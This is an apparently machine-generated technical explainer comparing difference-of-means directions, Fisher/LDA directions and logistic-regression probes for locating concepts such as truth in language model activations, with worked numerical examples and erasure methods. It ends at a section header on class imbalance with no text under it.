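# Difference-of-means and trained linear probes for locating concepts in language model activations

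## What the methods compute and what a claim of location means

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The models in *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) have activations between 1,600 and 4,096 numbers long. Researchers often report that a model represents a concept, such as the truth of a sentence, along a direction or in a small subspace of the space of possible activations.

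Researchers usually find a direction that separates true sentences from false ones in one of two ways. Some average the activations of the true sentences and subtract the average for the false sentences. Others train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the results, and use its weights as the direction. The two methods can give different directions from the same labelled data. Part of the disagreement comes from the different calculations, and part comes from the word "represents", which covers several claims.

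### Labelled activations and a little geometry

A simple example is the set of city statements in *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023). They wrote one true and one false statement for each city on a list. "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" is one of the true statements, and "The city of Baghdad is in China" is one of the false ones. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than the rest. They then ran the statements through the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, and kept the layer 15 activation at each statement's closing punctuation mark. Any claim based on such data has to specify the layer and token, because a direction estimated at layer 15 on the final full stop describes only the activations there. A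 claim about layer 30, or about the city's name, requires a new estimate.

Each statement is now a point in a space with d axes, where d is the length of the activation, and it carries a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A direction w is also a list of d numbers. Only the proportions between them matter, so researchers usually scale w to length 1. Multiplying w and an activation x entry by entry and adding up the products gives the dot product:

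w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … (d terms)

When w has length 1, the dot product of w and x is the projection of x onto w, which is how far x lies along that direction. A set of directions spans a subspace, which contains every sum of their multiples. One direction spans a line, and two that aren't parallel span a plane. Projecting an activation onto a subspace splits it into a part inside the subspace and a remainder at right angles to it.

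The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of two coordinates measures whether they rise and fall together. A covariance matrix collects these numbers in a table with d rows and d columns. The methods below need the within-class covariance matrix, Σ, which is computed by measuring each statement's activation from the mean of its own class, true or false. Σ therefore captures variation within each class, such as differences in city, country or length, but not the difference between the class means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, average the covariance matrices of the two classes, weighted by class size, Σ = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁, where π is the class prior, the share of examples with label 1.

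Eight invented activations, each with two coordinates, show how the methods differ. The false statements are at (−2, −1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 1), and the true ones are at (0, 2), (0, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4). The class averages, or centroids, are μ₀ = (0, 0) and μ₁ = (2, 3). In both classes, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is zero.

### Two classes, three directions

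The mean difference is the vector from one centroid to the other:

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀

For the eight points, the difference of means is (2, 3). Computing it requires no training or tuning. If the data come in pairs that differ only in the concept, the subtraction also cancels whatever the members of each pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The same vector, possibly rescaled, is often used for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output.

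A direction gives each activation a score, but classifying statements also requires a threshold above which a statement is called true. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold halfway between the projected centroids. With w = (2, 3), the centroids score 0 and 13, so the threshold is 6.5 and six of the eight points are classified correctly. The two errors are the false statement at (2, 1), which scores 7, and the true statement at (0, 2), which scores 6. Marks and Tegmark instead subtract the overall mean from all activations and set the threshold at zero, which is equivalent when the classes are the same size. Low accuracy may therefore be due to the threshold rather than the direction. AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, avoids this problem because it requires no threshold.

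The mean difference ignores spread within the classes. In the example the first coordinate is noisy and the second fairly clean, and a classifier would do well to trust the second more. The Fisher direction, which comes from the linear discriminant analysis (LDA) that R. A. Fisher published in 1936, makes this correction with the inverse of the within-class covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

When the coordinates do not covary, this amounts to dividing each entry of Δ by that coordinate's variance. Here that gives (2/4, 3/1), or (1, 6) after rescaling. The Fisher direction maximizes the ratio of the squared gap between the classes' mean scores to the variance of the scores within classes. The ratio is 13²/25, about 6.8, for the mean difference and 20²/40 = 10 for the Fisher direction. With a cut halfway between the class means, the Fisher direction classifies all eight points correctly.

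Real activations make the inverse troublesome. Σ has several thousand rows and columns, researchers tend to estimate it from fewer examples than that, and such a matrix has no inverse. The usual repair adds a number λ along its diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A very large λ outweighs Σ, so the direction is close to the mean difference, while a small λ leaves the correction almost unchanged. With λ = 2.5, the average variance in the example, the direction is about (1, 2.8), which lies between the two. Sadeghi and Becker vary λ to get a continuous family of directions. They measure λ in units of the average within-class variance per coordinate, because that average is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model, so raw values of λ can't be compared across models. They also warn that when there are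 too few examples and λ shrinks to zero, the formula gives the part of Δ that is perpendicular to every direction in which examples vary within their class, which is not the Fisher direction.

The trained probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns a score into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training finds the weights w and bias b that give the observed labels the highest probability. This also sets the threshold, because the probability is one half where w · x + b = 0. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes this built-in threshold as the method's key advantage over the mean difference.

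Most fits add a penalty, λ(w · w), to keep the weights small, and it affects the direction of w as well as its length. When a flat cut can separate the training classes perfectly, as it generally can with fewer examples than dimensions, a fit without a penalty never converges, because longer weights always raise the probability of the labels. As the penalty vanishes, the direction tends toward the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest empty gap between the classes. In the example that is (0, 1), because the false points reach up to 1 on the second coordinate and the true ones begin at 2. The first coordinate then has no effect. A very strong penalty brings the direction back to the mean difference. The same eight points have therefore yielded (2, 3), (1, 6) and (0, 1), all correctly computed. Logistic regression and the Fisher direction coincide in the idealised case of unlimited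 data from two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance.

Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The procedure in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* includes this step, together with a penalty of λ = 10. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised coordinates, so they are not comparable with a mean difference in the original ones. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) describes the conversion, which is to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. Cosine similarity between the two directions is meaningful only after this conversion. It is the dot product of the directions once each is scaled to length 1, and it equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they are perpendicular.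 The conversion does not remove every effect of standardising, because the penalty was applied to the standardised weights.

Marks and Tegmark use "mass-mean probe" for both the plain score Δ · x and the corrected score (Σ⁻¹Δ) · x, which is LDA. They apply the corrected score to new examples from the training data set and the plain one to other data sets. Later usage varies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses "mass-mean" for the plain mean difference. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the plain version DiM and keep "mass-mean" for the corrected one. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* calls the plain version "difference-in-means" and the corrected one "LDA". Readers therefore need to check whether the formula includes Σ⁻¹ before comparing a "mass-mean" result with others.

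### More than two classes

Many concepts have more than two values. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, work with 28 professions in short biographies. Yuan and Su work with 18 kinds of reasoning, such as modus ponens, and write each one in six forms, including English prose, Python code and mathematical notation. One direction is generally too few for K classes, and each method returns a matrix whose columns span a subspace.

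The mean difference can be extended to K classes by starting from a matrix whose columns are the K class centroids. Yuan and Su average the activations for each of 18 kinds of reasoning, over six forms and three instances, and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the 18 averages. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Because every average includes the same six forms, differences of form largely cancel, leaving mostly differences between kinds of reasoning.

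PCA normally begins by centring the K centroids, which means subtracting their mean from each one. The centred centroids add up to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. This is why Yuan and Su can vary the number of components only from 1 to 17. With two classes, the centred centroids are Δ/2 and −Δ/2, so the subspace is the line along the mean difference.

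Without centring, the subspace can have K dimensions. The extra dimension reflects where the activations as a whole sit relative to zero, which has little to do with the concept. If all eight points of the example are moved ten units along the first coordinate, the mean difference is still (2, 3), but the centroids are now (10, 0) and (12, 3). These span the entire plane, so removing that "truth subspace" would remove everything.

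The choice of which mean to subtract matters less. Subtracting any weighted average of the centroids gives the same span, provided the weights add up to one. The choice can still change the principal components within that span, and therefore the subspace formed by the first few.

Naowarat and colleagues do not mention centring when they describe centroid PCA. They say the subspaces they mainly study have as many dimensions as the concept has classes, but elsewhere they call the two-class gender subspace one-dimensional. The first description fits uncentred centroids and the second fits centred ones, so I would not rely on the exact dimension behind their centroid results.

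Those descriptions fit different matrices, so the exact dimension behind their centroid results is uncertain.

The covariance between activations and labels gives the same subspace. If each label is a one-hot vector of length K, with a 1 for the example's class and zeros elsewhere, we can compute the covariance of every activation coordinate with every label entry. Column k of the resulting matrix is πₖ(μₖ − μ), the centred centroid of class k weighted by the class's share of the examples, πₖ, where μ is the mean of all activations. The columns sum to zero and span the same K − 1 dimensions as the centred centroids. With two classes, both columns are multiples of Δ. Marks and Tegmark use this fact to connect the mean difference with concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from activations. LEACE, an erasure formula, starts from the same covariance and also adjusts for the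 overall spread of the activations.

LDA extends the Fisher correction to K classes. It uses the eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹Σ_B, where Σ_B is the between-class covariance, which measures how the class centroids spread around the overall mean. At most K − 1 of these eigenvectors have nonzero eigenvalues, because the centred centroids span at most K − 1 dimensions. With two classes, Σ⁻¹Σ_B maps every vector to a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ, so the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the Fisher direction.

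A logistic regression for K classes has one weight vector per class and makes the probability of class k proportional to exp(wₖ · x + bₖ). Naowarat and colleagues use all K weight vectors as the columns of their matrix. Here too, one dimension is redundant, because adding the same vector to every wₖ multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the probabilities. A squared penalty on the weights favours weight vectors that sum to zero, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. Without a penalty, a shared vector from the starting values can remain in the weights and add a Kth dimension.

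| Estimator | Columns of the matrix | Two classes | K classes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids, uncentred | μₖ | a plane | K dimensions |
| Centroids, centred | μₖ minus the mean of the centroids | the mean difference | K − 1 |
| Covariance with one-hot labels | πₖ(μₖ − μ) | the mean difference | K − 1 |
| LDA | eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹Σ_B | the Fisher direction | K − 1 |
| Logistic regression | weight vectors wₖ | the probe's weight vector | K, of which K − 1 affect predictions |

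To turn any of these matrices into a projection, one finds an orthonormal basis for the subspace it spans, usually with a singular value decomposition. If the columns of U are the basis vectors, then P = UUᵀ is the projection, Px is the part of an activation x inside the subspace, and x − Px is the remainder. Rounding errors can give a centred matrix a tiny nonzero Kth singular value, and code that keeps the corresponding direction adds an arbitrary direction to the concept subspace.

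### What "the concept is represented here" can mean

Suppose a researcher estimates a subspace and writes that the model represents truth there. The weakest reading is that a linear classifier can read truth from the subspace. One test of this is the classifier's accuracy on new examples when its only input is the projected activations, which Naowarat and colleagues call accuracy retention. The minimum baseline for that accuracy is always guessing the more common class. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) discusses a stricter baseline from earlier work, the control task, which assigns random labels to words because a probe can score well by memorising individual words. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier trained only on each prompt's instruction type and style. Accuracy depends on the classifier and data set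 as well as the model, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes. Using the example of refusal, where a model declines a request, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that good prediction supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

Saying that a concept is located in a subspace can also mean that it is nowhere else. High accuracy inside the subspace is not evidence for this, because activations can carry the same information more than once. In the eight-point example, the direction (0, 1) separates the classes perfectly, but the first coordinate alone still classifies six of the eight points correctly. To test the claim, researchers remove the subspace and train a new classifier on what remains. Naowarat and colleagues call this classifier's accuracy "leakage", and they use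 separate data to estimate the subspace, train the classifier and test it. Even if leakage is at chance level, the result applies only to the layer, token and kind of classifier tested. Papers also define "containment" differently. Naowarat and colleagues use it to mean that a concept is inside the subspace and absent outside it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses it to mean that the subspace holds little besides the concept, and uses a separate term, "stability", for whether other information survives outside the subspace.

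A different claim is that activations shift along this direction when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls such a direction a pattern, and uses the term filter for the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The natural evidence for this claim is a set of matched inputs, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the same sentence with "Toronto". Anything else that changes along with the concept weakens the evidence. True statements about cities are also more probable as text, so the vector from false to true may partly be a vector from improbable to probable. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements, in which the likely ending is often the false one. For example, their model ranks "France" highest among countries after "The city of Paris is not in". Joshi and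 colleagues use sentiment and topic to make the general point that if two concepts always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can assign a direction to one of them alone.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses such a criterion from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which a system must use the information in its activations to perform the task at hand. Only an intervention tests this directly. A researcher can add the direction to the activations and see whether the output changes, or remove it and see whether the model gets worse at something that depends on the concept. The two experiments can give different results. If removing the direction has no effect, the model may have used a second copy of the information outside the removed subspace. If adding it changes the output, later layers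 respond to it under the conditions of the test, but ordinary text may never move the activations that way.

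## What the mathematics says each direction recovers

A simple model of an activation shows what the mean difference and a linear probe each estimate when data are plentiful. Write the activation for a statement as

x = cv + ε

Here c is the concept, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the vector v is the change in the activation when c goes from 0 to 1. The vector ε contains everything else that differs between statements, such as topic, length and wording. Its coordinates can have any variances and correlations. The model's one strong assumption is that ε varies independently of c.

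### Patterns and filters

The average activation of the true statements is v plus the mean of ε, and the average for the false statements is the mean of ε alone. If ε has the same mean in both classes, subtracting gives Δ = v, however noisy ε is. If the true statements are also longer on average, Δ equals v plus a shift due to length, which more of the same data won't remove. In the model, truth moves every activation by the same amount. If the shift instead depends on the topic, and each topic is equally common in both classes, Δ is the average shift, which may not fit any single topic well.

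Predicting the concept is a different problem. Suppose we look for the weights w and constant b that minimise the average squared error between w · x + b and c. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ_T w = Cov(x, c)

where Σ_T is the total covariance, which measures activations from the overall mean instead of from their class means. Because ε is independent of c, the covariance on the right is Var(c)v, so the best linear predictor is proportional to Σ_T⁻¹v. The predictor therefore depends on all the other variation in the activations, while the mean difference does not.

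This predictor has the same direction as the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹Δ, even though one formula uses the total covariance and the other the within-class covariance. The two matrices differ only by a term along the mean difference, Σ_T = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying the Fisher direction by Σ_T gives

Σ_T Σ⁻¹Δ = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) Δ

The bracket is a positive number, so Σ_T⁻¹Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ point the same way. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to distinguish the direction for reading a concept from the direction in which the classes differ.

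The terms pattern and filter come from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call v the activation pattern and the predictor's weights the extraction filter. In their example, a surgeon needs the pattern to know where a brain function arises before cutting, while the designer of a brain-computer interface needs only the filter to decode the patient's state accurately. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

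They also prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the filter's score. For a single filter w, the pattern is

a = Σ_T w / Var(w · x)

Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one coordinate of the activation on the score w · x. When w comes from ordinary least squares without a penalty, Σ_T w is the covariance between activations and labels, so the conversion returns the mean difference. Other probes can give a slightly different direction. Noise left in a poor probe's score also affects the slopes and makes the pattern worse, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

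### Why a probe puts weight on noise

Two coordinates are enough to see the difference. Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the mean difference is (2, 0), both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their within-class correlation is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling true statements from false ones. Yet the Fisher direction is

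Σ⁻¹Δ = (5.6, −4.4), which is proportional to (1, −0.8)

This lies about 39 degrees from the mean difference and has a large weight on the useless coordinate.

The noise in each coordinate has two parts. One part, with variance 0.8, is the same in both coordinates and could be the effect of sentence length. The other, with variance 0.2, is independent for each coordinate. Because the coordinates share noise, the second helps estimate the noise in the first. If the second coordinate is one unit above its mean, the best guess is that noise has raised the first by 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes this predictable noise and cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.36. The gap between the class means stays at 2 because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes.

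For Gaussian classes with equal variance, the AUROC follows from the gap between the mean scores and the standard deviation within a class:

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor √2 appears because the AUROC compares two random scores, one from each class. Along the mean difference, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the AUROC is about 0.92. Along (1, −0.8), the standard deviation falls to 0.6 and the AUROC rises to about 0.99. The probe detects the concept better because its direction differs from the one in which the concept moves the activations.

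Haufe and colleagues start with a more extreme case, in which one electrode records signal plus heartbeat and another records only heartbeat. The ideal weights are (1, −1), so the heartbeat-only electrode gets as large a weight as the one that records the signal. In their next example, the electrode without class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. The sign of a weight can also mislead. In the example above, the weight of −0.8 does not mean that the second coordinate falls when a statement is true.

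*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) defines suppressor variables as inputs that help a prediction without depending on its target. In its example, a model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also uses a noise measurement from an unaffected region. An explanation based on the model's weights could mark both regions as important.

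Converting the filter back to a pattern corrects this in the two-coordinate example. With equal class sizes, the total covariance has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −0.8) gives the pattern (1.36, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated data, where they knew the true pattern. They used 100 data sets, each with 1,000 measurements on an eight-by-eight grid of channels. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor that partly overlapped it made up 60%, and random noise made up the rest. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights raised this to 0.65, and a squared penalty raised it to 0.76. After conversion to patterns, all the classifiers reached between 0.96 and 0.99, as did the plain covariance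 of each channel with the label, which for two classes is proportional to the mean difference. All three sets of weights were large in a corner of the grid that held only the distractor, so even penalised weights don't reliably show where the signal is.

In the same simulation, when Haufe and colleagues used each channel's correlation with the label instead of its covariance, agreement with the true pattern fell to 0.87. Correlation divides by the channel's standard deviation, so channels with a strong distractor appeared to carry less signal than they did. Standardising activations before taking a mean difference has the same effect, unless one then multiplies each entry by its coordinate's standard deviation.

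*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. The probes use activations from a model's written reasoning, labelled by whether patching them into another run recovers the correct answer. The median cosine similarity between a probe's pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both models. The median between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. These results confirm that the probes' weights and the class difference point in very different directions in real activations. They cannot show that the class difference is the effect of the concept alone, because a confounder would affect the pattern and the mean difference in the same way.

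### What is left after removing each direction

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to remove a concept from the activations. Projecting out a direction u of length 1 replaces x with x − (u · x)u. The covariance between the new activations and the concept is then

Cov(x′, c) = Var(c)(v − (u · v)u)

which is zero only if u is parallel to v. Projecting out the filter removes the score that one particular probe used, but part of v remains, and a new probe can read the concept from it.

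In the example, projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves only the component of the activations along (0.8, 1). The class means still differ by 1.6 along that line, where the standard deviation is about 1.71, so the AUROC is about 0.75. Projecting out the mean difference leaves only the second coordinate, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the mean difference is the better direction to remove even though it is the weaker detector.

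LEACE, the erasure formula, uses both directions. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* explains, it uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is in an activation, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, with the overall mean at zero, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂), while projecting out the mean difference gives (0, x₂). Neither result contains any information about the concept. LEACE changes the activations less, by an average squared distance of 1.36 instead of 2, because it keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

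The same argument applies to training a later classifier not to depend on a concept. If the classifier has weights r, switching the concept on changes its score by r · v, so the right condition is r · v = 0. Making r perpendicular to the filter doesn't ensure this. In the example, r = (0.8, 1) is perpendicular to the Fisher direction, but switching the concept on still raises the classifier's score by 1.6.

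### Two families between the probe and the mean difference

Varying λ in the regularised Fisher formula, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, gives a family of directions between the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹Δ and the difference of means Δ, called the ridge family. The formula multiplies the component of Δ along each eigenvector of Σ by 1/(e + λ), where e is the within-class variance along that eigenvector. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the within-class variation is uncorrelated. When λ = 0, the components with the highest variance shrink most relative to the others. When λ is much larger than every e, all components shrink by nearly the same factor, so the resulting direction is close to that of Δ. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so the Fisher direction gives the component along (1, −1) nine times the relative weight of the component along (1, 1).

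For the example, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)).

| λ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC along it | AUROC after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 3 | (1, −0.2) | 11° | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 weakens detection only slightly and brings the direction much closer to the pattern. The trade-off may be less favorable in real activations, because it depends on how unequal the variances are.

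The other family comes from continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. For a direction u of length 1, let V(u) be the total variance of the score u · x, and let R²(u) be the squared correlation between that score and the concept, a measure of predictivity. Continuum regression chooses the direction that maximises

R²(u) × V(u)^γ

With γ = 0, only predictivity counts, and the result is the least-squares probe, or Fisher direction. At γ = 1, the result is exactly the mean difference. As γ grows without limit, variance dominates and the result tends to the first principal component of the activations, which doesn't depend on the labels.

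*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* proves this last fact in a few lines for classes of equal size, and the argument extends to any class prior. The covariance of the score with a 0/1 label is π(1 − π)(u · Δ), and the variance of the label is π(1 − π). The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so

R²(u) = π(1 − π)(u · Δ)² / V(u)

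Multiplying by V(u) cancels the denominator and leaves π(1 − π)(u · Δ)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (u · Δ)² is at most the squared length of Δ, with equality only when u is parallel to Δ. The mean difference therefore maximises predictivity times variance. A probe's direction can be one along which activations vary very little, as long as that variation closely tracks the concept.

In the example with equal class sizes, the Fisher direction has predictivity 0.74 and variance 0.83, with a product of 0.61. The mean difference has predictivity 0.5 and variance 2, with a product of 1. The first principal component is (1, 0.55). It lies 29 degrees from the mean difference, on the opposite side from the Fisher direction, and has variance 2.44 but predictivity 0.31.

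Between the Fisher direction and the mean difference, the two families contain the same directions. Setting the derivative of the continuum objective to zero, while holding the length of u at 1, gives

u ∝ (Σ_T + λI)⁻¹Δ, with λ = γV(u)/(1 − γ)

for γ between 0 and 1. Replacing Σ_T with Σ doesn't change this direction, for the same reason as before. The families part ways at the mean difference, where the ridge family ends and continuum regression carries on towards the principal component.

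In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested this whole range on Waterbirds, a data set of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In Goodfire's version, every training bird appears on the background that matches its class, so a classifier can score well using only the background. The researchers estimated a background direction for each of several values of γ, then trained classifiers on frozen activations from the vision model DINOv2, with a penalty for relying on that direction. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

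Directions at the Fisher end gave the lowest accuracy, about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, which was lower than with an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy then rose quickly to a plateau between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell again as the direction turned towards the principal component. This fits the derivation, because a classifier penalized along the filter can still use the background along v. The mean difference wasn't a sharp optimum, since near γ = 1.5 the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better than with the mean difference, while the linear one stayed level. The check covers only one concept in one vision model, with backgrounds that the researchers could swap. It also measures how useful a direction is for a training penalty, so it is weaker evidence about where language models represent concepts.

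### When logistic regression matches the Fisher direction

So far the probe has been a least-squares predictor. Logistic regression shares its direction in the idealised case of unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, because the logarithm of the odds that a statement is true, given its activation, is then

½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + log(π/(1 − π))

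The squared terms in x cancel because both classes share Σ, so the log-odds are Δᵀ Σ⁻¹x plus a constant. Logistic regression assumes log-odds of this form, so without a penalty it recovers w = Σ⁻¹Δ. The class prior affects only the constant. If the covariances differ, the squared terms don't cancel and a linear score can't match the true log-odds everywhere, so the fitted direction generally differs from Σ⁻¹Δ.

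The departure is more drastic when there are more dimensions than examples. A linear probe with d weights and a bias has d + 1 adjustable parameters, so it can fit any set of scores on n examples in general position when n is at most d + 1. It can therefore separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Suppose a direction w of length 1 separates the training examples, and let mᵢ be the distance of example i from the cut on its correct side. Multiplying the weights and the bias by t gives a total loss of

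Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−t mᵢ))

where Σᵢ means the sum over examples. This always falls as t grows. For large t, each term is close to exp(−t mᵢ), and the examples nearest the cut dominate. At t = 20, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 1.5. Among long weight vectors of equal length, the lowest loss therefore goes to the one that puts the nearest examples as far from the cut as possible. That is the maximum-margin direction, and a vanishing penalty leads to it because it lets the weights grow without limit.

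The limit, the maximum-margin direction, depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap. Moving any other example changes the class means and the covariance, but it doesn't change this direction unless the example reaches the edge. The ridge formula has a different limit when examples are this scarce. As λ shrinks, only the part of Δ outside the within-class variation remains, so all training examples in a class get the same score. The ridge limit matches the maximum-margin direction when every example lies exactly at the edge of the gap, but not in general. Sadeghi and Becker therefore don't extend their conclusions beyond the ridge family to trained logistic probes.

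With a strong penalty on its weights, logistic regression instead recovers the direction of the mean difference, Δ. If training starts with zero weights and a bias that predicts the class prior π for every example, the loss falls fastest in the direction π(1 − π)Δ. A strong penalty stops the weights from moving much further than this first step.

### What every useful linear predictor has in common

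All of these probes share one property with the mean difference. Nora Belrose proved this on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, partly to explain why Marks and Tegmark were able to change a model's outputs with the mean-difference direction. The theorem allows for noisy labels and for a model that uses a slightly different concept from the one researchers labelled. It assumes only that the model reads its concept with a linear score, β · x + α, and that this score predicts the researchers' labels better than any constant would.

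Any linear score that has a lower expected loss than the best constant satisfies β · Δ > 0. This theorem holds when the loss is convex in the score, never rises with the score when the label is 1, and never falls with it when the label is 0. Logistic loss meets these conditions.

The proof is by contradiction. If β · Δ ≤ 0, then the mean score of the true statements, m₁, is no higher than that of the false ones, m₀, and the overall mean score m lies between them.

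1. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality applies, and the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that class's mean score.
2. Replacing m₁ with m raises the score for the true statements or leaves it alone, so their loss can't increase. Replacing m₀ with m lowers the score for the false statements or leaves it alone, so their loss can't increase either.
3. The result is the loss of a predictor that gives every statement the score m. The original predictor therefore did no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

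If the class means are equal, Δ is zero and β · Δ can't be positive, so no linear score has a lower loss than a constant. Projecting out the mean difference therefore prevents both logistic regression and least squares from improving on a constant, on the distribution that supplied the means. A linear score may still rank most true statements above false ones. As a contrived example, suppose every false statement scores 0, nine in ten true statements score 1, and the rest score −9. Both class means are 0, so the theorem rules out any gain in logistic loss from this score, but its AUROC is 0.9. Equal means guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 only with further assumptions, such as the Gaussian classes used above.

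Conversely, under logistic loss, any direction with β · Δ > 0 becomes a useful predictor with the right scale and bias. Adding a small positive multiple of β · x to the best constant changes the loss at an initial rate of −π(1 − π)(β · Δ), which is negative. Half of all possible directions therefore qualify, including some that are barely useful.

Belrose applies this to edits that add a multiple of a direction u to an activation. Adding au changes the model's score by a(β · u). If u is the mean difference Δ and a is positive, the theorem guarantees that the score rises for every useful predictor. For any direction u not parallel to Δ, some β has a positive product with Δ but a negative product with u. By the converse, a scaled version of that β gives a useful predictor, and the edit would lower its score. The mean difference is therefore the only direction that raises the score of every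 useful predictor, and in that sense it is optimal in the worst case.

Belrose's proof of this last step lets the component of β perpendicular to Δ grow without limit. This allows too much, because very large weights can make the loss higher than a constant predictor's. The same conclusion follows from the argument from the converse, which doesn't need this assumption.

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect, not its size. Any useful predictor can be moved towards the best constant predictor by shrinking its weights, and by convexity it stays useful along the way. Its response to an edit along Δ can therefore be made arbitrarily small. The worst-case effect of an edit along Δ is thus zero, which is approached but never reached, while every other direction has a negative worst case.

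A predictor can detect a concept very well and still respond weakly to an edit along Δ. Dividing the second coordinate by ten in the two-coordinate example changes the Fisher direction to (1, −8), because the second weight must grow tenfold to cancel the same noise. Its AUROC is still 0.99, but it now lies 83 degrees from the mean difference. An edit along Δ changes its score by only 12% as much as an equally long edit along the predictor's own weights. Projecting out the predictor's direction now leaves an AUROC of 0.92, almost exactly the AUROC of the mean difference alone. The angle between a probe and the mean difference therefore depends heavily on the scale of the coordinates, and a large angle doesn't mean that either calculation has failed.

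In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, directions at the probe end of the ridge family had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the overlap is well above chance. But if a model read the concept with exactly those probe weights, moving an activation along the mean difference would change the concept's score only 25 to 46 percent as much as moving it the same distance along the probe.

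## How class imbalance affects each method

When a model rarely lies, researchers collect thousands of honest answers and only a handful of lies. This imbalance can change the estimated direction, its classification threshold and the amount of noise in the estimate. These effects need separate treatment because fixing one can make another worse.

### Sampling error in the mean difference

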